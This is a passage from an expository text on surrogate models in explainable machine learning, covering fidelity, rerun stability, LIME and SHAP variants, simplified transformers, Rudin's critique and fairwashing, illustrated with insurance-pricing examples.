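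The result depends on which version of SHAP the analyst uses. *Interventional* SHAP values, the kind calculated so far, are computed by filling in missing features without regard to their correlation with the known ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that these values credit only features the model uses. *Observational* SHAP values take the correlations into account, so a feature can get credit merely because it is correlated with one the model uses. The table gives both versions for the young driver with a powerful car.

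| SHAP version | Black box: age | Black box: power | Surrogate: age | Surrogate: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Observational | +2.08 | +1.92 | +1.92 | +2.08 |

With observational values, the two models seem to rely on the features in almost the same way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both versions have their uses, and that observational values can be better for discovering which features matter in the world. A fidelity test compares the models themselves, so interventional values are the better choice, even though they require predictions for unusual combinations of features.

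Agreement on SHAP values is a stricter test than agreement on predictions. If two models have the same average prediction and the same SHAP values for a case, they also make the same prediction for it, because the SHAP values add up to the difference between that prediction and the average. But two models can make the same prediction with different SHAP values, as in the young driver example.

Henckaerts and colleagues made an informal comparison of this kind for their three customers and found the explanations very similar. Both models attributed the high-risk customer's claim rate to the same features, such as living in Brussels and being young. But the sizes of the effects were not directly comparable, because SHAP values add to the rate and GLM effects multiply it. The models' predictions for this customer also differ by 36%, so two models can agree on which features matter and still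 disagree on how much.

### How often do the reasons differ?

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared predictions and attributions for eleven language models. People often study an open model in the hope of learning about a closed one, though these models are not surrogates in the usual sense because they were not fitted to each other. The main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how much the log-odds of each model's two possible answers changed when the researchers removed one sentence or word at a time.

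The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for their log-odds, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, and only 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. For the sentence effects, shuffling the attributions gave an estimated floor of 0.175, and repeating the measurements gave an estimated ceiling of at least 0.913, so measurement noise alone cannot explain the disagreement between models.

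Part of the gap arises because pooling all the questions makes the predictions look more similar than they are. Two models that tend to answer correctly will have high log-odds for the "yes" questions and low log-odds for the "no" questions, even if their confidence varies differently within each group. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. On questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, attributions agreed more closely than predictions did. An analyst should measure agreement in both predictions and attributions within each class as well as overall.

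*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) is more encouraging. It compared several models trained to imitate the same simulation and found that those with similar prediction errors also had highly correlated SHAP values. Engineers often vary a simulation's inputs independently, so models would have fewer correlated features to substitute for one another. In observational data such as insurance records, good fidelity is weaker evidence that the simple model makes its predictions for the same reasons as the black box.

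### What a fidelity report must state

- The version of the black box, the source and number of the test inputs, and whether either model learned from them.
- The measure and its formula. For classes, also the decision threshold, how often the black box predicts each class, and the agreement within each.
- The same measure for a constant model and for a model of the same type fitted to the outcomes, preferably with a control surrogate.
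- Fidelity and average error for each important group, with the group's size, and the largest differences for individual cases.
- The accuracy of both models on the same rows.
- How well the attributions agree, with the explanation method, its version and the data used to fill in missing features.
- Stability alongside fidelity, because *φ-Table* (2025) found datasets on which a surrogate's coefficients were stable despite only moderate fidelity, and one on which fidelity was moderate and the coefficients were unstable.

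## Testing whether the result survives reruns and new inputs

A fidelity figure describes one simple model on one set of inputs. If an insurer reran its procedure, it might get a different price table because several steps involve random choices. The drivers who ask for quotes next year may also differ from those in the test data. An analyst should test how much the simple model changes between runs and how well it matches the black box on unfamiliar inputs.

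### Where the variation comes from

Retraining the black box with another seed or another sample of policies gives a somewhat different function, even if accuracy hardly changes. Explanation methods that rely on random samples add more variation. *Green LIME* (2025) attributes the differences between LIME runs to LIME's randomly generated artificial cases, and notes that two runs can even conflict. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides this variation, since another seed would have given another explanation.

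SHAP values also depend on the background data, the rows that supply values for the features not yet fixed. In the example with three policyholders, the SHAP value of age for policyholder A was 8.5. If the background contains only B and C, both older drivers, the average prediction falls from 13 to 7.5 and A's SHAP value for age rises to 12.75, although neither A nor the black box has changed. SHAP values computed with different random samples of several hundred rows would differ much less. But deliberately restricting the background, such as to current customers, can still shift every value.

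Results from grouping algorithms with a random starting point also vary between runs. maidrr has no random start, but it can magnify a small change in a curve. Near the λ at which it switches from two groups to one, a slight change in the curve determines whether the feature stays in the model.

A surrogate's final fit depends on the queries, and a shifted model's depends on the recorded claims. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) separates the variation that comes from the queries from the uncertainty in the black box itself. More queries reduce that variation, but only more training data can reduce the black box's uncertainty.

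### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which source matters most, an analyst can rerun the procedure as follows:

1. Save one complete run, including the black box, the background rows, the explanation outputs, the groups, the simple model and every seed.
2. Change one source of variation and rerun all the later steps with their saved seeds. Repeat this at least 20 times.
3. Restore the saved run and do the same for the next source.
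4. Run a final batch in which everything changes, because the sources can interact.
5. Compare all the resulting models on the same test inputs.

| Source | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The training seed or, in a separate batch, the sample of training policies | Query inputs, background rows, later seeds |
| Explanation sampling | The seed for artificial cases or feature orders | Black box, background rows |
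| Background data | The random sample of rows | Black box, explanation seed |
| Grouping | The algorithm's starting point | Explanation outputs |
| Final fit | The queries (surrogate) or a resample of the recorded claims (shifted model) | Groups or selected features |

Suppose a driver's predicted rate has a standard deviation of 0.9 claims per 100 policies when only the black box changes, and 0.3 when only the explanation's random samples change. If the two effects are independent, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.95$. Removing the sampling noise would lower it only to 0.9, so the insurer would gain little from computing the explanations more precisely.

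Twenty runs are enough to find large problems but give only rough percentages. If 86% of runs give the same tree, the standard error of that figure is 8 percentage points with 20 runs and 3.5 points with 100.

### What to compare

Predictions matter most to customers, so the insurer could report how many drivers' prices change by more than 5% between runs. The usual score for comparing chosen features is the Jaccard index, the number of features two runs share divided by the number used by at least one of them. To measure the stability of the structure, the analyst can count how often the most common tree appears. Zhou, Xu and Hooker treat two trees as having the same structure if they use the same feature at every split. This ignores the thresholds, so a tree that splits age at 25 would match an otherwise identical tree that splits it at 60.

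Comparing the structure of two runs can give a different result from comparing their predictions. If young drivers own nearly all the powerful cars, one run may split on age and the next on engine power. The structure then changes completely, but the predictions for the recorded policies hardly change.

For attributions, the usual approach is to average a similarity $s$ over all pairs of $R$ runs:

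$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b} s(E_a, E_b),$$

where $E_a$ lists the importance of each feature in run $a$. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation for $s$ in a study of LIME on images of documents. It keeps the division of the image into regions fixed and changes only the artificial cases. Otherwise the scores from two runs would refer to different regions.

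Whether two runs count as consistent can depend on the choice of similarity measure $s$. Suppose they give three features the importances (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, because the largest feature dominates it. Spearman's correlation is 0.5. Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that both runs put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, is 0.33. The Jaccard index of the two most important features is also 0.33.

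*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models in Text-based Explainable AI* (2025) shows the same problem in searches for small text edits that change LIME's explanation by more than a set amount. When Kendall's tau was used to measure the change, the search succeeded almost every time, mainly because LIME's rankings change between runs even when the text doesn't. With a weighted Jaccard index, the search rarely succeeded except at the most lenient threshold. An analyst therefore needs to know how much explanations vary for an unchanged input before attributing a difference to a change in the input.

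### Two splits that are nearly tied

Suppose an analyst grows a surrogate tree from 1,000 queries. With unlimited queries, splitting first on age would improve the fit by 0.101 and splitting on engine power would improve it by 0.100. With 1,000 queries, each estimated gain has a standard error of 0.004. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates averages 0.001 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.004 = 0.0057$. The probability that engine power appears better is

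$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.001}{0.0057}\right) = \Phi(-0.18) \approx 43\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choice of first split is therefore close to a coin toss, and a different first split can change everything below it. With 100 times as many queries, the standard errors fall to 0.0004 and the probability falls to $\Phi(-1.77) \approx 4\%$.

### Approximation trees

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, use this effect to decide how many queries each split needs. Their algorithm does the following at every node:

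1. Generate artificial cases by adding noise to the recorded rows that reach the node, and label them with the black box's predicted class probabilities.
2. Find the best split. For each alternative, estimate the probability that a fresh sample would put it ahead.
3. Add up these probabilities. If the total is below a chosen tolerance, make the split.
4. Otherwise, calculate how many queries would be enough, generate them, and test again without the alternatives that are far behind.
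5. If the number of queries reaches a cap, use the best split found so far.

The analyst sees only the observed gap $d$ between two splits, which contains noise of its own. A fresh sample would add the same amount of noise again, so the variance in the test is twice that of a single estimate. If $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the estimated gap after $n$ queries, the required number is

$$n' > \frac{2\,z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

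where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for a tolerance of 10%. If the analyst in the example observes a gap of exactly 0.001, $\sigma^2$ is 0.032 and the split needs about 105,000 queries. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. The real test estimates the variance of the gap directly, because both splits use the same queries and their errors are usually correlated.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker tested the method on a random forest trained on 1,000 artificial cases with five features. They built 100 trees from the same forest at each of three caps on the number of queries per split. With a cap of one million, all 100 trees had the same structure, while lower caps gave less repeatable trees. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases, and raising the cap hardly changed this.

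Getting the same tree on every run was harder with real data. The second forest predicted severe depression from an 88-question survey with 836 respondents. With up to 500,000 queries per split, 86 of 100 runs gave the same tree. This tree uses at most five questions per person and, according to Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, retains 90% consistency, presumably with the forest. Some splits probably reached the query limit without a clear best question, because the survey has so many similar ones.

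More queries make the tree repeatable for only one black box. They allow more precise estimates of that black box's gains, but retraining it changes the gains themselves. Suppose retraining shifts each of the two gains in the example by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.003. Unlimited queries would make each retrained black box's tree perfectly repeatable, but in about 41% of them the order of the gains would reverse and the tree would start with a different feature. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker acknowledge that they did not assess this source of variation.

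The method uses a test based on the forest's uncertainty to decide when to stop splitting the tree. Statisticians can estimate how much a random forest's predictions would vary with another training sample. If the predictions within a node differ by no more than this, further splits would probably describe noise. In 500 artificial datasets where one split was correct, the test allowed that split in 497 and never allowed another. On the survey data, the tree reached its maximum depth while the test still detected real differences. The test can show whether another split is justified, but not whether a retrained forest would lead to the same one.

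Zhou, Xu and Hooker extend the method to rule lists and formulas. They generate many candidate models, group them by structure, and compare the average loss of the best candidate from each group. The same sample-size formula applies to the gap in loss. If two structures make nearly identical predictions, the required number of queries can be very large, so this method also needs a cap on queries. Limiting the size of the simple model helps, because larger models have more possible structures.

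### Recent measurements of local surrogates

The most recent stability scores are for variants of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, attributes instability to small changes in the input, the artificial cases, repeated runs and the underlying black box. Published tests usually cover only some of these, so their scores are hard to compare.

In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the input slightly. They argue that LIME does badly when all its artificial cases fall on one side of the black box's decision boundary. ABLE starts from points near the case and changes each one just enough to reverse the black box's prediction, then changes it back. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the boundary.

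Khadka and colleagues tested 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets, with 100 cases per dataset and ten seeds. They added a little noise to each case and computed the Jaccard index between the five most important features before and after. The table gives averages over all the networks.

| Method | Jaccard index, top five features | Fidelity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.878 | 0.502 |
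| GLIME (samples closer to the case) | 0.903 | 0.502 |
| USLIME (samples where the black box is uncertain) | 0.880 | 0.516 |
| CALIME (samples that respect causal links) | 0.435 | 0.612 |
| ABLE, most stable version | 0.932 | 0.880 |
| ABLE, version with highest fidelity | 0.915 | 0.906 |
| ABLE, version that needs only predictions | 0.901 | 0.831 |

Replacing one of five features gives a Jaccard index of 4/6, or 0.67. If at most one feature ever changed, LIME's average would correspond to a change in about 37% of cases, and the average for ABLE's most stable version to a change in about 20%. Some differences between the methods were much larger than the averages suggest. For one network trained on forest cover data, LIME scored 0.311 and ABLE's most stable version scored 1.000.

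The car evaluation data have only six features, so two random sets of five would already have an average Jaccard index of 0.72. This makes the stability scores look better than they are. Unless the seed was fixed, the scores also combine the effect of the noise with LIME's ordinary variation between runs. Khadka and colleagues measured each method's fidelity in its own neighborhood, and ABLE's is small, so part of its lead in fidelity may come from being tested on an easier region.

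*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports a rerun test that keeps the case the same and changes only the artificial cases. The score is the average cosine similarity between runs. The black box is a neural network with four hidden layers, and the table shows five of the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Stability: linear | Tree | Neural tree | Fidelity ($R^2$): linear | Tree | Neural tree |
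|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Stability can also vary within one dataset. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes running LIME ten times per case on models of energy systems. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection, but for predictions of energy use they varied more near the boundaries between building types, perhaps because the black box's predictions change abruptly there.

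"Stability" can also mean that a method's prediction error varies little from case to case. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu use the word this way in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, where they replace LIME's straight line with one that can bend and call the result more stable. For a random forest trained on wine data, the standard deviation of the error was 0.008, compared with 0.077 for LIME. This is useful evidence about fidelity, but a method with the same error on every case could still give a different explanation on every run.

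### Stable and wrong

On the California housing data, the linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time but reproduced only 30% of the variation in the black box's predictions. Khadka and colleagues' results include similar cases. For one credit network, LIME had a perfect Jaccard index of 1.000 but an $R^2$ of 0.385.

The earlier black box that predicts $6 + (a-50)^2/50$ claims per 100 policies for a driver of age $a$ shows how this happens, because the best straight line for ages 20 to 80 is flat. If the analyst fits the line to 1,000 random ages, its slope varies between runs by only about 0.01 claims per year of age, so the analyst would conclude from every run that age hardly matters. More queries would make the slope even more stable, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

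A rigid model can be stable simply because it can't change much. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, the neural decision trees were less stable than linear surrogates on all eight datasets but had higher fidelity on seven. The paper suggests the extra variation could be an advantage because it may increase the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That can help only analysts who run the method several times and have a way to choose among the results. An analyst who runs it once needs both the stability and fidelity scores.

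### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

Even a simple model with high stability and fidelity can fail on inputs unlike those used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Their simplified models are edited copies of the originals. An attention block decides which earlier tokens to use by comparing lists of numbers, and Friedman and colleagues simplified this comparison in three ways:

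- They kept only the few directions in which the lists vary most.
- They replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- They made the block use only the token with the highest score.

The first two methods learn what to keep from 1,000 training sequences, while the third uses no data.

In the first task, a two-layer transformer had to close brackets in the right order. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The transformer was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

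With only four directions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably, although the original still got almost everything right, so an analyst who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the original. A simplified model that used only the highest-scoring token matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where an analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

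The likely reason is that the main directions capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which is usually sufficient for familiar sequences. The original model also uses finer distinctions that account for little of the variation in the training data but matter for new sequences.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head (part of an attention block) at a time, and compared the simplified model with the original only on characters that the original had predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original less often on the new languages than on Java. The largest gaps were for words that had appeared earlier in the function. For one head, agreement on these words was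 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages.

Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause a problem, so an analyst has to test the particular change that matters. These networks were small, and simplifying several parts at once might cause larger gaps. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unfamiliar data when building the simplification might reduce the gaps in some cases. Transcoders also learn from activations on a particular set of texts, so they may need the same test on unfamiliar inputs.

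### Training a surrogate against shifted data

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani try to prevent such failures during fitting. Instead of the loss on the recorded inputs, their method, ROPE, minimizes the loss after the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\min_{g} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(g(x^{(i)}+\delta),\, f(x^{(i)}+\delta)\big).$$

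The set $\Delta$ limits how much any one feature can change and how much they can all change in total. For a linear surrogate, the algorithm repeatedly finds approximately the worst change to an input and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input. For rules, it tries a random sample of changes.

This can make the surrogate use the same feature as the black box. In the earlier example of young drivers with powerful cars, a surrogate that used only engine power agreed on 98% of policies with a black box that used only age. If $\Delta$ allows engine power to change while age stays the same, that surrogate has a large loss, while one that uses age has none. More generally, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst-case absolute error is at most $\varepsilon$, a permitted change to one feature moves the two models' predictions by amounts that differ by at most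 $2\varepsilon$ on average.

When the surrogate is too simple to match the black box everywhere, this protection somewhat reduces fidelity on familiar inputs. In the earlier example of the curved age effect, the recorded drivers might all be aged 20 to 30. The straight line with the smallest maximum error for these drivers stays within 0.25 claims of the black box, but is off by 4.25 claims at age 40. A line chosen for ages 20 to 40 is off by at most 1 claim in that range, but its maximum error for the recorded drivers is four times that of the first line.

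Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on bail records from two states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. They built each surrogate on data from one place, then measured how often its labels matched a neural network's in both places. They also tested global surrogates that each combined several local models from LIME or SHAP, as well as MUSE, which produces two-level rule sets. The table gives agreement in the original place first, then in the new one.

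| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
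| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The single logistic regression lost the least agreement at the new place, but mostly because its agreement was lower to begin with. It never had higher agreement than LIME there. The versions with several models are more convincing. They matched or nearly matched the best alternatives at the original place and clearly beat them at the new one, but the reader has to understand several models instead of one.

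The results do not show how robust training itself affects agreement, because they include no ordinary single logistic regression or rule set for comparison. The single ROPE models may have lower agreement partly because each is one model, while LIME and SHAP use several. Each dataset also has only one real shift, and ROPE protects only against changes similar to those in $\Delta$.

An insurer can test any simple model the same way, by building it without data from one region and then measuring its fidelity there. If the insurer keeps the black box running, it can also measure fidelity on each month's new quotes without waiting for claims.

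## Deciding whether the simple model may explain or replace the black box

An analyst who has tested a simple model can use it to explain a black box that still makes the decisions, to help audit that black box, or to replace it. The use determines which test results matter and who is harmed when the two models disagree.

For the invented high-risk driver, the GLM predicted 36% more claims than the boosted model. If the insurer sets the price with the boosted model and explains it with the GLM, the driver gets reasons for a higher claim rate than the one used to set the price. If a regulator audits the boosted model by reading the GLM, the regulator may object to a surcharge that the insurer does not apply. If the insurer replaces the boosted model with the GLM, the driver's technical price rises by 36%.

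| Use | Test results that matter most | Who bears the cost of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Agreement on the case in question, in both prediction and attributions; the same explanation on every rerun | The person who receives the explanation and acts on it |
| Auditing | Fidelity and average error for each group, on inputs the auditor chose | People the black box treats unfairly, if the surrogate hides it; the black box's owner, if the surrogate shows unfairness that does not exist |
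| Replacing | The simple model's own accuracy, fairness and stability on new cases | Customers who pay too much, and the insurer where it charges too little |

The simple model's accuracy hardly matters for explaining or auditing the black box, because the simple model has to reproduce the black box's mistakes. If the simple model will replace the black box, its fidelity to the black box is mainly useful for finding the customers whose prices will change.

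### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her central argument is that an explanation is wrong for some cases unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case it equals the black box and people need only the explanation.

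Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and someone who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it. The error rate can be higher among the people who need an explanation. Suppose a bank's black box declines 200 of 1,000 applicants and the explanation model disagrees with it on 100. If all 100 are among the declined, half of the declined applicants would get their reasons from a model that would have approved them.

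However, the bank has both models, so it can find these 100 people by running both on every applicant. It can then withhold the surrogate's explanation when the models disagree, as XCCSHAP does with its companion trees. These applicants get no explanation from the surrogate, instead of one from a model that made the opposite decision.

This check cannot detect a surrogate that makes the same prediction for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.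 A linear model that cannot fit a curved effect of age may attribute part of that effect to race.

The other half of the dilemma, that a perfect explanation makes the black box unnecessary, is true only if people can read the explanation. Vidal and colleagues converted tree ensembles into single trees that copy them exactly. The smallest such tree for the pulsar data could replace its forest, but the smallest for the breast cancer data was far too large to read.

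An explanation can also be true without reproducing the black box. For example, a bank can verify the statement "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" by querying the black box again with that one change. The statement doesn't describe how the black box treats other applicants, so the bank still needs the black box. Although such statements can be true, Rudin considers them insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the decision differs from person to person.

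Rudin suggests calling most of these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms suit a partial dependence curve, which correctly averages the black box's predictions and misleads only when someone takes it as the reason for a particular decision. Her argument is therefore strong against giving customers a surrogate's reasons as the black box's own, but weaker against using a surrogate to get a general picture.

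### Simplifications that help and simplifications that deceive

Some philosophers of science reply that a model can be false in places and still help people understand. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) discusses Fleisher's argument that feature-importance methods such as LIME work in the same way, by simplifying the black box, picking out the features that make a difference, and focusing on one pattern that led to the decision.

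In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez also defends simple surrogates but denies that they are idealizations of either standard kind. Scientists use the first kind only until they have enough computing power to remove the simplifications, whereas removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would just give back the black box. The second kind keeps only the true causes of a phenomenon. We cannot claim that a surrogate does this, because several equally accurate surrogates may use different features.

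Páez instead treats a surrogate as a tool that provides understanding if it helps people use the black box and work out what it would do with different inputs. He requires that the surrogate approximate the black box reasonably well and that user studies show its intended readers understand it. Such studies are uncommon. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

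These conditions are not enough for every purpose, as one of Páez's examples shows. He suggests that patients could use Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree to find lifestyle changes that would lower their risk. But the forest behind that tree predicted diabetes poorly, so a patient could learn how to get a better classification from the forest without lowering their actual risk. Páez accepts that such surrogates do not provide causal information, so advice based on them needs separate evidence.

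Sullivan agrees that a simplification can be false without being a problem, and asks which simplifications deceive. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between particles, which is harmless because they make almost no difference to the question being asked. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modelers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. The distance nitrogen travels was essential to the question of who caused the pollution, so the assumption put too much of the blame on farms. The modelers later removed it.

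Her framework has four parts, and a simplification fails if it falls short on any of them or if they do not fit together:

- The purpose of the explanation, such as understanding a decision or learning how to get a better one.
- The kind of simplification, with a justification for using it for that purpose.
- The ideals behind it, and a rule that tests whether the explanation meets them.
- What the recipients see, and whether they understand its purpose and limits.

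Sullivan considers three possible rules for methods that claim to keep only the features that make a difference. *Map* requires $e(x) = b(x)$ for every input $x$, where $b$ is the black box and $e$ is the explanation model. *Elimination* requires that removing the features the explanation marks as irrelevant does not change the black box's decision. *Prob* requires only that another rule holds with a probability above some threshold.

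Map requires the perfect match described in Rudin's dilemma. Elimination avoids the dilemma because an explanation can pass the test for one decision without reproducing the black box elsewhere. A surrogate can also fail Elimination despite high fidelity. In the earlier example, a surrogate that used only engine power agreed on 98% of policies with a black box that used only age. For a young driver with a powerful car, the surrogate treats age as irrelevant, but changing the age alters the black box's prediction, so the surrogate fails the test.

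Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably fall short. In a 2019 comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box in about 85% of cases. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination. But other researchers have built classifiers whose most important feature LIME and SHAP fail to reveal, which suggests that neither method passes that test reliably.

Counterfactual explanations can fail because their presentation does not match their purpose. If an applicant's race was the main reason for a rejection, advice to pay off debt may still be useful, but it hides that reason. Sullivan accepts this omission only if the applicant knows that the statement is advice, not an explanation of the decision.

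### Surrogates chosen to look fair

The owner of an unfair black box can exploit the fact that many surrogates fit it about equally well. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favors one demographic group but tells rejected applicants that they would have received the loan if their income had been twice as high. Applicants who believe this lose the chance to contest an unfair decision.

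Researchers call it *fairwashing* when someone creates the false impression that a model is fair. *Fairwashing* introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for short rule lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K.$$

Disagreement is the share of cases on which the rule list and the black box differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Raising $\beta$ makes the search favor lists that look fair.

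In the experiments, a hypothetical company has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. The black boxes were random forests, and LaundryML produced 600 rule lists for each of two datasets. Aïvodji and colleagues kept the lists with at most half the black box's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity. On US census data about income, the chosen list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of cases and reduced the apparent gap between men and women from 13 points to 5.8. On data about reoffending, the apparent racial gap fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which would probably make an auditor suspicious.

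Misleading explanations were easier to produce for individual complaints. The experiment covered 2,634 women in the income data who received a negative prediction and for whom the forest was noticeably unfair among similar people. With $\beta = 0.9$, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that matched the forest's prediction for her but had no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

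A surrogate with high fidelity can still misstate the black box's gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a black box approves 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that approves the same people plus 25 more women halves the gap and still agrees with the black box on 97.5% of cases. More generally, if the two models disagree on a share $d$ of cases and the smaller group makes up a share $\pi$ of the people, the surrogate's gap can be wrong by up to $d/\pi$. With 5% disagreement, the error can reach 10 points for two equal groups and 25 points if one group is a fifth of the total.

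In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues repeated the attack with four kinds of black box and four definitions of unfairness. The table shows the results for logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the black box.

| Dataset | Groups compared | Black boxes' gap in positive predictions | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
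| Bank marketing | Aged 30–60 and others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | African American and white | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

The credit result is less worrying than it looks, because those black boxes were only slightly unfair. Hiding half of the much larger gap on COMPAS reduced fidelity more.

Aïvodji and colleagues also found that two ways to catch a manipulated surrogate are unreliable. An auditor might test the surrogate on people the company did not know about, but its fidelity and unfairness were similar for new people. The auditor might also wait until the company updates its black box and check whether the surrogate still matches it. But on the income data, a surrogate built to fairwash a neural network matched that network on 95% of cases and three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

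They propose measuring the risk instead, by finding the least unfair surrogate that still reaches a given fidelity. If its unfairness gap is far below the black box's, the company could have chosen a misleading surrogate. Misleading surrogates were easier to produce on the income data than on COMPAS. An auditor can learn from this whether fairwashing was possible, but not whether it happened. They also suggest training a classifier to recognize manipulated surrogates, perhaps from low fidelity in particular subgroups, but leave this for future work.

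The best defense is to measure fairness on the black box itself, not on a surrogate. An auditor who can query the black box, or see its past decisions along with people's group membership, can calculate the gap between groups directly. A surrogate can then help find which features cause the gap. The auditor should fit this surrogate independently, or have the company commit to a procedure and a random seed in advance. Otherwise, even an honest analyst may understate the problem by running an unstable procedure ten times and submitting the most presentable result.

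### When the readable model makes the decisions

Most of these objections disappear when the simple model replaces the black box. The GLM's coefficient for young drivers is then the reason their price is higher, and there is no other model whose reasons could differ. Fairwashing also no longer works as a deception. If the company in the income example used LaundryML's rule list to decide, the gap for those people would actually fall from 13 points to 5.8.

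A replacement has to run without the black box, which rules out companion trees and networks whose inputs depend on the black box's SHAP values. The analyst should also check that the replacement is good enough by measuring its accuracy against new outcomes and its fairness on its own predictions. A readable model can still be unfair, for example because a region stands in for race, but people can find and dispute that region's entry.

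A model with fewer inputs is also less exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that even a 1% rate of typing errors would affect more than half of all forms. If errors are independent, the share for 130 inputs is $1 - 0.99^{130} = 73\%$, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Users of a readable model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this.

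Claim rates change over time, so an insurer also has to update its GLM. It can keep the groups and estimate new coefficients from recent claims without a black box. Checking whether the groups are still suitable takes more work and may require training a new black box.

### Would a directly trained model have done as well?

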